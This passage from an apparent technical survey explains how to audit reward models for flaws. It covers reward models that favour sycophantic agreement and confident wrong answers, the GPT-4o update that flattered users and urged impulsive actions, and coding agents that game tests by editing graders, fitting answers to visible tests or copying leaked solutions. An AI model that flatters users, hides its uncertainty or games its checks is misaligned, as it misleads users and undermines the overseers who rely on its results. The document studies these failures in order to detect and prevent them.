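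As contrastive pairs, these comparisons give a recall of 5% against short corrections and 55% against explained ones on the hardest misconceptions. The sycophantic answer was the same in both cases, so much of the 95% miss rate against short corrections must come from their lack of explanation. A fourth response, a short answer that only agrees, would have shown how much. The researchers also chose each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts using a related reward model, which made these answers unusually strong. The figures therefore show how the reward scores very persuasive agreement, which an ordinary policy may seldom write.

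People made similar mistakes. Five crowd-workers without internet access judged each pair of responses, one sycophantic and one explaining the correction. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The workers were not the users who held the false beliefs, so wanting their own opinions confirmed can't fully explain their mistakes.

To see how the reward model would affect a policy, Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. This requires no training, and a larger N optimises more strongly for the reward. For comparison, they made a "non-sycophantic" version of the same reward model by prefacing each conversation with an exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. With N up to 32, selection with the ordinary version consistently produced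 more sycophantic responses than selection with the modified one. Compared with no selection, however, the ordinary version reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, by contrast, two kinds increased: tailoring feedback to whether the user liked a text, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

A harder test used a policy instructed to be sycophantic, with N set to 4,096. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model selected a sycophantic response about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an oracle that always prefers truthful responses. The oracle fails only when none of the 4,096 responses is truthful, so a truthful response was available for about three quarters of these misconceptions. The reward model still selected a sycophantic one in about two thirds of those cases. This fraction can't be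 used to calculate recall, because a single truthful response may have had to outscore thousands of sycophantic ones.

The researchers ranked the difficulty of each misconception by the probability Claude 2 assigned to it being true. A reward model from the same developer may make the same factual errors, so some of its failures may not be sycophancy. Later work removes those cases.

### Agreement when the user is wrong and when the user is right

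In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available reward models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. For each model, they kept only the questions on which the correct option scored highest when the user suggested no answer. They then added a sentence such as "I think the answer is X" to each question and scored responses that each stated one answer.

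Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion is called regressive sycophancy. Agreement with a correct one is called progressive sycophancy, even though a good assistant should agree in that case. An evaluation needs to measure both rates, because a reward that always favours disagreement has a perfect regressive rate of 0%.

Under our labelling rule, the regressive rate is the miss rate, so recall is 1 minus the regressive rate. Agreeing with a user who is right counts as clean, so the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the progressive rate. J is therefore the progressive rate minus the regressive rate.

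| Reward model | Favours agreement, user wrong | Favours agreement, user right | R | F | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 76.3% | 4.1% | 0.72 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 69.2% | 10.7% | 0.59 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 41.7% | 0.4% | 0.41 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 56.9% | 16.0% | 0.41 |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 36.7% | 39.8% | −0.03 |

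The AllenAI model and the small Skywork model have the same J but fail in different ways. The AllenAI model rewards agreement with most users who are wrong, but almost never penalises agreement with a user who is right. The Skywork model makes both mistakes fairly often. DeBERTa, an older model, favours agreement in about 60% of cases whether or not the user is right.

This order does not match the models' order on general accuracy. Skywork-Llama-8B scores 89.4% on RewardBench 2 and Skywork-Qwen-8B scores 85.4%, but Skywork-Qwen-8B has the higher J here. The AllenAI model is ten points more accurate than the small Skywork model (79.8% against 69.8%) but no better at separating the two kinds of agreement.

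These values of J can't go straight into the GRPO equation, where R and F describe responses to the same prompt. Here the misses come from prompts with wrong suggestions and the false alarms from prompts with right ones, and GRPO never compares responses across those prompts. On a question where agreeing with the error scores higher, training pushes towards agreement, however well the reward does on other questions. A policy that learned to follow the reward perfectly on every question in the test would agree with wrong users 24% of the time under Skywork-Qwen-8B and 58% under the AllenAI model, so a policy that started at 10% would become more sycophantic under either.

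Comparisons between the models are also approximate because each has its own set of questions, and a weak model keeps some of them by luck. DeBERTa's RewardBench 2 accuracy is 26.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four responses, so almost any added sentence might have changed many of its choices. The irrelevant-sentence control from the previous section would measure how many.

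The rate varies widely between subjects. Skywork-Llama-8B favoured agreement with the error on 51% of grade-school mathematics questions but on 12% of questions from PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers. A developer who trains mainly on mathematics should therefore expect a miss rate well above the overall 31%. The test responses contain no working, so the rates might be higher or lower for full solutions.

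### How a preference for agreement grows during training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how such a reward changes a policy. They start from an idealised form of training with a KL penalty, in which the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here r is the reward, and β is larger when the KL penalty is weaker.

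Suppose that on one prompt, where the user is wrong, the original policy agrees with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over its agreeing responses, m₀ the average over its correcting responses, and Z the average over all of them. Then

change in the probability of agreeing = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

The policy becomes more sycophantic on that prompt exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the formula simplifies to

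change ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

The difference in brackets is the reward tilt, the mean margin from the previous section with its sign reversed. As in the GRPO equation, the factor p(1 − p) keeps the change small when the policy almost always corrects the user.

Stronger optimisation can reverse a reward's effect on agreement, because e^(βr) gives extra weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a constructed case, and the following example is its mirror image. Suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing responses score 0, and the tenth scores 5. Agreement averages 0.5, so the average reward favours correction. If the policy initially agrees 20% of the time, that falls to 19.3% at β = 0.2 but rises to 59% at β = 1. An auditor who calculated only the average would have passed this reward, so it is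 worth comparing the top few per cent of scores in each group as well as the means.

The paper also traces the tilt to the people who compare responses. A reward model usually learns scores whose differences match the log-odds of one response beating another. If it fits the comparisons exactly, its tilt has the same sign as the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one. The reward can therefore favour a different response type from the one labellers choose most often. For example, if agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, labellers choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward will favour correction on average.

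Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the tilt is larger when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses, since someone who holds a misconception is likely to prefer answers that repeat it.

### Measuring the tilt and testing its prediction

The researchers took questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set and added two kinds of pressure. In one, the user suggests an answer but admits doubt. In the other, the user objects to the assistant's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to put factual accuracy first. Three reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters scored all 128 responses.

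Responses that agreed with the user's error had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user suggested an answer.

A reward that ignored agreement would show a positive tilt on about half the prompts by chance, so these rewards discourage agreement more often than they encourage it. With 64 responses on each side, the standard error of the gap is about 0.18 of the standard deviation of scores within a group. If a prompt's measured gap is smaller than about 0.35 standard deviations, the true gap could be positive or negative. An auditor can report those prompts separately.

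Style is a more serious problem. The instruction to support the user also forbade any acknowledgement that the user might be wrong, so the agreeing responses were probably more assertive and encouraging. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this but did not control for length or sentiment. The prompts also vary in quality. In one example, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a factual error.

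The results may disagree with those of Fein and colleagues because the responses differed. Both studies include a reward model built on DeBERTa-v3. It favoured agreement with the error on 63% of questions when each response was one sentence, but on only about a third of prompts when the responses were full explanations.

The tilt predicted whether selection would make a policy's responses more or less sycophantic. The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt, then applied best-of-N to responses from a different model, which had no instruction to agree or disagree. As N increased, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive tilt and less so on prompts with a negative one. Some relationship was likely because the same reward model supplied the tilt and made the selection. But the tilt was measured on another model's instructed responses, and its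 sign still predicted the direction of change in the policy's own responses. This supports using written pairs to find prompts where selection may increase sycophancy.

There is less evidence on training itself. A public PPO-trained version of the same policy was more sycophantic than the version before PPO. But Shapira and colleagues did not train that version, and the reward used to train it may have had a different tilt from the ones they measured.

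This account would also explain the mixed results from 2023. A reward can favour agreement on a third of prompts and still reduce sycophancy overall, if it discourages agreement on the other two thirds by a similar amount. The falling average then hides the prompts on which sycophancy grows, so an audit should report the share of prompts on which the reward favours agreement alongside the overall mean.

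### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the responses as overly supportive but disingenuous and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

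According to the longer account, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, and that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

As with ArmoRM's heads, the total depends on the weights, so a reward can get worse even if every grader stays the same. Suppose the primary grader scores a sycophantic response 0.4 below a frank one, and the feedback grader scores it 0.6 above. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI published neither margins nor weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the total difference is −0.32 + 0.12 = −0.20, and training discourages sycophancy. With weights of 0.5 each, the difference is −0.20 + 0.30 = +0.10, and training encourages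 it. An auditor therefore has to retest the total whenever the weights change.

The situation in the untested conjecture about labellers also arises with user feedback, because the person who clicks the thumbs-up wrote the prompt.

OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so its review before release did not test for the problem, although it had discussed the risk and had research under way on related issues. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did a small user trial. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the trial liked it. The trial was hardly an independent check, since it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward signal was adding to training.

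Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch. Its explanation of the cause remains the company's own early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the feedback signal, and it suspected that users' saved memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

### Which kinds of agreement to count

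A test made of questions with wrong suggestions, like the one by Fein and colleagues, might well have missed what went wrong with GPT-4o, because a model can support an angry message or an impulsive plan without saying anything false. A reward can penalise agreement with every factual error and still favour flattery, so the labelling rule should treat agreement with errors and flattery as separate forms, with recall measured for each.

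An auditor can test a reward for flattery without a correct answer to compare against, by measuring whether its scores depend on the user's attachment to the work. Sharma and colleagues asked assistants for comments on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, and varied whether the user claimed to have written or to like the text. The two-prompt design from the previous section applies the same test to a reward. The auditor uses the reward to score a favourable and a critical review of a weak essay, first after "I wrote this" and then after "I did not write this", and compares the gap between the two reviews' scores under each prompt. Some change in tone may be desirable when the user wrote the essay, so both reviews should be equally polite and differ only in their assessment of its quality.

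Factual agreement raises a different difficulty, because users are often right and their opinions are evidence. Fein and colleagues also looked at questions that each reward model got wrong without help. After a correct suggestion, the AllenAI model favoured the right answer in 70–96% of these cases, depending on the dataset, and Skywork-Qwen-8B did so in 35–57%. Skywork-Qwen-8B, which best resisted wrong suggestions, therefore made much less use of correct ones. The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is entangled with useful information in these models, which makes it hard to remove.

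How often users are right affects which responses are penalised. If users were right in four cases out of five and a policy always agreed with them, about 18% of Skywork-Qwen-8B's penalties would fall on correct agreement, compared with about 38% of Skywork-Llama-8B's. A policy trained with Skywork-Llama-8B may therefore learn to contradict users for no reason. The auditor should use real conversations to estimate how often users are right.

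Researchers also disagree about how much of the behaviour comes from the reward. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through 741 saved stages of training. They gave each model a short moral story, wrote its first verdict for it, and then had the user state an opinion or challenge the verdict. Most of the models already yielded to the user before post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on example answers. Post-training then made them yield more or less, with a median change of 11 percentage points on one measure. This fits the view that a reward adjusts existing behaviour, but not the common claim that preference training creates sycophancy.

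Huang and Cai separate deference from capitulation, which other tests often combine. Deference is moving towards whatever opinion the user states, and capitulation is giving up an earlier verdict under pressure. To measure capitulation, they subtract the rate at which a model gives up its verdict after a neutral message. This correction is large for some models. OLMo-3 7B, at the end of its first stage of pretraining, dropped its assigned verdict 46% of the time after the neutral message. The study counts a change of verdict whether or not the first one was correct, so its rates measure susceptibility to pressure, not factual error.

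It also found that models that yield to users' errors at similar average rates do so on different questions. For Tülu-3 8B, using the model's own checkpoint from preference training to predict which questions it would yield on removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while using a model trained differently from the same base removed 19%. A list of risky prompts taken from a related model is therefore a weak substitute for sampling the policy being trained.

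### Auditing several wordings

The way a user expresses a view can change the result, so an audit that uses one template measures recall only for that template. The invented example below starts with 150 questions on which the correct answer scores higher than a wrong one after a neutral message. For each question, the auditor words the user's suggestion in three ways, writes each wording once with a wrong answer and once with the right one, and compares the scores of a response that agrees and one that disagrees.

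| User's message | Agreement scores higher, user wrong | Agreement scores lower, user right | R | F | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I think it's X, but I'm not sure" | 24 | 9 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| "I've checked, and it's X" | 54 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| "I teach this subject, and it's X" | 84 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| All three | 162 | 12 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.61 |

When the user claims to teach the subject, agreeing with the error gets the higher reward on more than half of the questions, and recall has a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.52. This is easy to miss because the pooled J is 0.61 and J is positive in every row.

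This blind spot depends on how users write, which a policy can't control, unlike a word or format that it can add to any response. But the policy can still vary its responses according to the user's message, so training on this reward could produce a model that corrects hesitant users and agrees with mistaken users who claim expertise. The overall rate might fall at the same time, as in the earlier two-form example.

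The next step is to calculate the tilt of the total reward for each wording, using several agreeing and several correcting responses to every question, and then to sample the policy's responses to users who claim expertise. If the tilt for these users is positive and the policy sometimes agrees with their errors, the reward fails for this group regardless of the pooled figure.

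## Rewards that prefer a confident wrong answer

A reward signal can also teach a model to sound certain when it is wrong. The target behaviour in this section is confident error, meaning a wrong answer given with no sign of doubt. Correct answers count as clean. Wrong answers that admit uncertainty do too, because they warn the user to check.

### The order a sound reward should give

A hedge is a phrase that expresses doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model able to judge a question should score four possible responses in this order:

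correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

An auditor can test each neighbouring pair separately.

| Comparison | Should score higher | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and direct, correct but hedged | Direct | False alarm: the reward penalises directness in a correct answer |
| Correct but hedged, wrong but hedged | Correct | The reward does not recognise the error, but neither response is a confident error |
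| Wrong but hedged, wrong and direct | Hedged | Miss: the confident error earns more than the same error with a warning |

It is also a miss if a direct wrong answer outscores a correct one, hedged or not. A question that passes all three tests can't fail this way, because each response has a single score. If the third test fails, comparing the direct wrong answer with the hedged correct one shows whether sounding certain raises the score more than being right does.

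The first and third tests give F and R. A reward that always scores the hedged version higher has perfect recall but a J of zero. Training on it would lead the policy to hedge everything.

The order doesn't say how unsure a policy should be before it hedges. That depends on the size of the gaps. Suppose a policy's answer has a probability p of being correct, and a hedge adds a points to the score of a wrong answer and takes b points from a correct one. Hedging then raises the expected reward if

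(1 − p) × a > p × b, or p < a / (a + b)

If a and b are both 0.6, hedging raises the expected reward when the answer is less than 50% likely to be correct. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, the answer must be less than 20% likely to be correct. If the hedge lowers the score of wrong answers as well as correct ones, hedging never raises the expected reward, however unsure the policy is.

### Appending a stated confidence score

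Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, traced overconfidence to the reward by adding confidence scores to existing responses. They took pairs of preferred and rejected responses from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and added an instruction to each prompt asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10. They then made two copies of each response that differed only in the final rating, which was a random number from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other.

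All the reward models tested tended to score the high-confidence copy of a response above the low-confidence copy, whether people had preferred or rejected the original. When the preferred response had a low confidence rating and the rejected one had a high rating, the rejected response scored higher much more often than it did without ratings. The bias was weaker when the prompt didn't ask for a rating, so that instruction was part of the cause.

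These results don't translate directly into recall, because a rejected response isn't always wrong. One of the prompts asks how to detail a car, and a response to it might lose for being vague or badly organised. To measure recall on confident error, an auditor needs questions with known answers.

Leng and colleagues also asked models to rate their own confidence before and after preference training. Two models, one trained with PPO and the other with direct preference optimisation, gave a wide range of ratings before training and mostly high ones afterwards.

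The effect on calibration, or how well stated confidence matches accuracy, depended on the training prompts. Calibration is usually measured by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. When Llama3-8B answered without showing its working, ordinary PPO with prompts that did not ask for confidence ratings reduced this error on four of six datasets, largely because accuracy rose. In another run with the same reward model, some prompts did ask for ratings, and the error ended above its starting level on five of the six datasets.

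On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the model's average confidence was about 87% before training, 89% after ordinary PPO and 99% after the run with confidence prompts. Its accuracy was 41%, 47% and 44% respectively. The confidence figures are rough estimates, made by adding the calibration error to accuracy and assuming that the model is overconfident at every level. The same reward model therefore had much more effect on stated confidence when the policy's training responses included confidence ratings for it to score.

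### Hedged answers to questions with known answers

Fein and colleagues tested verbal hedging by comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They used the same five reward models and the same kinds of multiple-choice question as in their sycophancy test. The table gives our averages of their results, with the four question sets weighted equally.

| Reward model | Direct correct beats direct wrong | Hedged correct beats direct wrong | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong |
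|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 13% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 26% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 5% |
| DeBERTa | 50% | 40% | 34% |

The last column is recall on the third test. All five models usually score a wrong answer higher without the hedge, and two of them do so about 95% of the time. The AllenAI model scores the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time on PlausibleQA, which is the only exception on any question set.

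DeBERTa has the highest recall, but it doesn't detect confident errors any better than the other models. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, its recall is 38%, and its false-alarm rate is 36% on questions where it ranks the plain answers correctly and 51% on the rest, so J is close to zero or negative. Its preference for directness is weaker than the other models', but it depends little on whether the answer is correct.

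The second column shows that a reward model can penalise a hedge more than an error. When only the correct answer is hedged, Skywork-Llama-8B scores the wrong answer higher more than half the time. Fein and colleagues report that hedging the correct answer lowers accuracy by 22.6% on average. The 22.6 is in percentage points, since the drops for individual models range from 9.4 to 30.6 points and average 22.6. Accuracy across the five models falls from about 66% to about 44%, a relative fall of about a third.

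These results all come from one hedge attached to one-sentence answers. A policy may write more useful hedges, such as "I'm sure of the year but not the month", which a reward might score differently, so this audit also needs several wordings.

### Testing whether confidence labels track knowledge

In a second test, Fein and colleagues check whether a reward model favours high confidence mainly on questions it can judge. For each question, they first record whether the correct option gets the highest score. They then add "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to the correct answer and record which version scores highest. They used words instead of Leng and colleagues' 0–10 scale because some reward models favoured particular numbers.

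Finally, they calculate the Spearman rank correlation between the label each reward model prefers and whether that model got the question right. A well-calibrated reward model would prefer the high label on questions it gets right and a lower one on questions it gets wrong. The correlations were 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, 0.27 for the AllenAI model, 0.18 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.07 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and 0.00 for DeBERTa.

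Even the best of these correlations is weak. Suppose a reward model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and there are only two confidence labels. If it favours "high" on 63 of those 70 questions and on 18 of the other 30, the correlation is 0.35, but the model still favours high confidence on 60% of the questions it got wrong.

The correlation doesn't measure how often the reward model detects confident errors, because the test attaches confidence labels only to correct answers. Skywork-Llama-8B has the best correlation of the five reward models, yet it almost always scores a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. To measure recall with labels, an auditor can attach "high" and "low" to the same wrong answer and count how often the "low" version scores higher.

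### Controlling for length

The hedged answer in these tests is seven words longer than the direct one. If a reward model gives longer answers lower scores, some of the apparent penalty for hedging may be a penalty for length.

To isolate the effect of length, Fein and colleagues built triplets of responses to grade-school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one wrong solution (184 words on average). The same model then rewrote the correct solution more verbosely, at an average of 477 words. A reward that tracks correctness should score both correct versions above the wrong one.

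DeBERTa showed the familiar preference for long answers. It scored the correct solution above the wrong one 50% of the time when the correct solution was concise, which is no better than chance, and 84% of the time when it was verbose. The four newer models preferred short answers. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 81% with the concise correct solution to 56% with the verbose one, so it scored a shorter wrong solution above the verbose correct one on 44% of problems. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from 75% to 68%.

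Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. Some of the fall may instead come from mistakes or repetition that a small model can add when it pads a solution to nearly three times its length.

A correlation between length and reward would not have revealed the problem. In RewardBench 2, all five models tend to score longer responses higher, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. But longer responses in a mixed set may be better, whereas the triplet compares two versions of the same solution.

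Length probably doesn't explain most of the penalty on hedging. Among the newer models, the AllenAI model loses the most accuracy from verbosity (25 points) but the least from hedging. Skywork-Llama-8B loses the least from verbosity and the second most from hedging. Four models are too few to settle the question, and the effect of seven extra words may differ from that of 300.

An auditor can determine whether a particular reward penalises a hedge for its doubt or its length by using the same kind of length control as for flattery. The control could be "Having read the question, I can say the answer is X", which has as many words as the hedge but expresses no doubt.

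Penalising length during training can also make a model express more confidence. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. In some runs they also deducted 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in a response. The responses became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, didn't change. The deduction was based only on length and was separate from the reward model, so an auditor who tested only the reward model would have missed its effect on confidence and accuracy.

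In the runs without the deduction, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, even though Skywork-Llama-8B scores direct errors above hedged ones in about 95% of pairs. A strong preference in contrastive pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that training will raise a policy's confidence. Training may have left confidence unchanged because the policy's responses to ordinary prompts rarely differed in how much confidence they expressed, which would also fit the small effect of Leng and colleagues' ordinary PPO run.

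### Separating ignorance from bias

One reasonable objection to treating a preference for direct answers as a fault is that directness is often a virtue. In the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI (2025) asks for straightforward answers without "excessive qualifications" where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. For example, a model asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports should just say yes. This supports scoring a direct correct answer above a hedged one, as the four-way order does, but it doesn't justify scoring a wrong answer higher because it sounds certain.

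The second objection is that a reward model can't penalise an error it doesn't detect. If it scores the plain wrong answer above the plain correct one, it is scoring the wrong answer as if it were correct. It is then consistent to score the direct version of that answer above the hedged version, because a correct answer should score higher when stated directly. The result still counts as a miss, but it comes from a failure to identify the correct answer, not from a bias towards confidence.

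A reward model may prefer a confident wrong answer because it misjudges which answer is correct or because it is biased against hedging. To separate these causes, an auditor first checks which plain answer scores higher on each question, then splits the hedging results by whether that answer is correct. If the model ranks the plain answers correctly but still scores the direct wrong answer above the hedged one, misjudgement can't be the explanation. If it ranks the plain answers wrongly, it is treating the correct answer as an error, so without a bias it should score the hedged version of the correct answer above the direct version.

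The table gives Fein and colleagues' figures for how often the direct version of the correct answer scored higher than the hedged version. GSM8K-MC is a multiple-choice set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Reward model and question set | Plain answers ranked correctly | Plain answers ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, PlausibleQA | 84.6% | 23.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, GSM8K-MC | 99.9% | 99.6% |
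| Skywork-Qwen-8B, MMLU | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| DeBERTa, MMLU | 64.1% | 48.6% |

On PlausibleQA, the AllenAI model's preference for directness largely follows how it rates the answer. On the mathematics problems, it shows a clear bias towards directness, scoring the direct version higher whether or not it ranks the plain answers correctly.

For wrong answers, the averages in the earlier table give a lower limit on how often bias is responsible. Skywork-Llama-8B ranks the plain answers correctly on 73% of questions, but scores the hedged wrong answer above the direct one on only 5%. Even if all of that 5% falls within the 73%, the model scores the direct wrong answer higher on more than 90% of the questions it ranks correctly. The same calculation gives minimums of 65% for the AllenAI model and 32% for DeBERTa. For each of the four newer models, more than half of the misses must come from questions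 on which it ranked the plain answers correctly.

As in the sycophancy test, a weak reward model ranks some answers correctly by luck. This matters most for DeBERTa and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, which rank 50% and 59% of the plain pairs correctly. A stricter rule would count a question as known only if the correct answer outscores three wrong ones, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time. The auditor could also require the correct answer to win by more than an ordinary paraphrase changes the score.

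The split matters because the two causes need different fixes. Fein and colleagues reduce the bias by editing the reward model's internal activations, but that can't supply facts the model lacks. For questions that depend on those facts, the reward needs an answer key or a grader that knows more. The overall recall should still include both groups.

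## Cheating on coding tasks that tests and judges fail to penalise

Developers can grade programming tasks by running the code instead of asking a model whether it looks right. The reward usually comes from a test suite. Some developers add a language-model judge that reads the whole trajectory, which is the record of an agent's messages, commands and edits. Test suites and judges both miss bad solutions, but they tend to miss different ones.

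In this section, a response shows the target behaviour if it fails to solve the task as asked or tries to get credit some other way. Clean responses solve the task honestly.

### Four forms of the behaviour

| Form | What the policy does | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong code that passes weak tests | Makes a mistake that no test checks for | More thorough tests |
| Answers fitted to visible tests | Produces the right results for the cases it has seen, without a general solution | Hidden tests with other inputs |
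| Interference with the grader | Changes the tests or the program that runs them | A separate monitor, or tests the policy can't reach |
| Meeting only the letter of the task | Satisfies the stated check but defeats its purpose, such as extending a time limit instead of speeding up slow code | A judge or person who understands the purpose |

In some environments, cheating can take a fifth form, copying a leaked answer. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a large training run, identifies open training sets that exposed the official solution or the names of hidden tests. A copied solution is correct, so it passes every test, and only someone who reads the trajectory can tell it was copied.

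Comparing a weak test suite with a strict one doesn't separate honest mistakes from cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 problems with 26 kinds of deliberately exploitable checker and one secure checker. The researchers measured cheating by how much more reward a policy earned from the exploitable checkers than from the secure one. In one training run, many of the apparent cheats were honest programs with bugs that the exploitable checker's tests didn't cover.

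The labelling rule also has to cover failed attempts to cheat. An agent that deletes one failing test but still fails another has tried to cheat, even though it earns nothing. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared monitors trained to detect every attempt with monitors trained to detect only successful cheats, using 173,561 trajectories from Qwen3-8B. They measured how often each monitor scored a cheating trajectory above a clean one for the same problem, where 50% is chance. When the policy could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successes ranked successful cheats correctly 88–99% of the time but attempts only 13–65% of the time. Monitors trained on all attempts ranked attempts correctly at least 96% of the time.

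Attempts to cheat are also easy to miss during labelling. The researchers found about a quarter of the 34,273 cases of cheating in that dataset only after extending their labelling beyond an initial screening.

### How often tests accept wrong code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch (a set of code changes), which passes if the project's tests pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, took 49 of these tasks and asked language models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then compared each passing patch with the project's official fix, first line by line and then by running both on several inputs.

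| Attacking model | Tasks where a patch passes but differs from the fix | Tasks where it differs on an input the report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, with part of the official fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, with part of the official fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is stricter because a patch that differs from the official fix only on other inputs may be a valid alternative. The results show that the rate depends on both the attacker and the tests.

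The survey by Gupta and Joshi quotes older figures from this audit, in which a known-wrong patch passed on 28.5% of tasks after repeated search and on 18.4% after a single attempt. A later check found that on three of the 14 tasks behind the higher figure, the only passing patches were the official fix or equivalent to it, which lowered the rate to 22.4%. The 18.4% figure predates that check. Attackers often reproduce the official fix when they haven't been shown it and so don't know to avoid it. Sonnet 5.5 did so in 31% of its passing patches.

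These percentages count tasks on which at least one wrong patch passes, not individual wrong patches, so none of them is a miss rate. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of tasks, but only 18 of its 127 patches both passed and differed from the official fix. A policy that isn't looking for loopholes may find fewer. Two results on DeepSWE, a newer set of tasks, give lower bounds. Rajan's attacker got a wrong patch accepted on 9 of 112 tasks (8%), while a review of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models confirmed only 12 as wrong (0.9%).

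Other studies report what share of accepted patches is wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an average of 7.8% for three systems on SWE-bench Verified. *UTBoost* (2025) found 15.7%, but only on 26 tasks already known to have weak tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests for code that the original tests never run and for requirements that they cover but don't properly check. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the added tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had passed before (2,184 of 11,041).

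Recall can't be calculated from these shares alone. Suppose 7.8% of accepted patches are wrong and every rejected patch is wrong. If a policy writes 1,000 patches and 500 pass, the tests accept 39 wrong patches and reject 500, so recall is 93%. If 900 pass, the tests accept about 70 wrong patches and reject 100, so recall is 59%.

Wrong patches that pass their tests also reach training data. Rajan examined 873 trajectories from the data used to fine-tune an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests with a patch that was not identical to the official fix. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong, and estimates using other model reviews ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%. No person checked these judgements. One of the patches judged wrong detected the tests' own inputs and looked up prepared answers, which suggests that answers fitted to the tests occur in ordinary training data as well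 as in deliberate attacks on the tests.

MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, sampled programs from a small model before training and found that 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed a much larger set of extra tests. Failing the extra tests doesn't prove that a program is wrong. During training, the original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the extra ones, and Zhang's inspection confirmed errors in 47.6% of them, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. Most of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, time limits or differences in convention. Since about 15% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, about 7% of rewarded programs had confirmed errors.

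### Tests that reject good solutions

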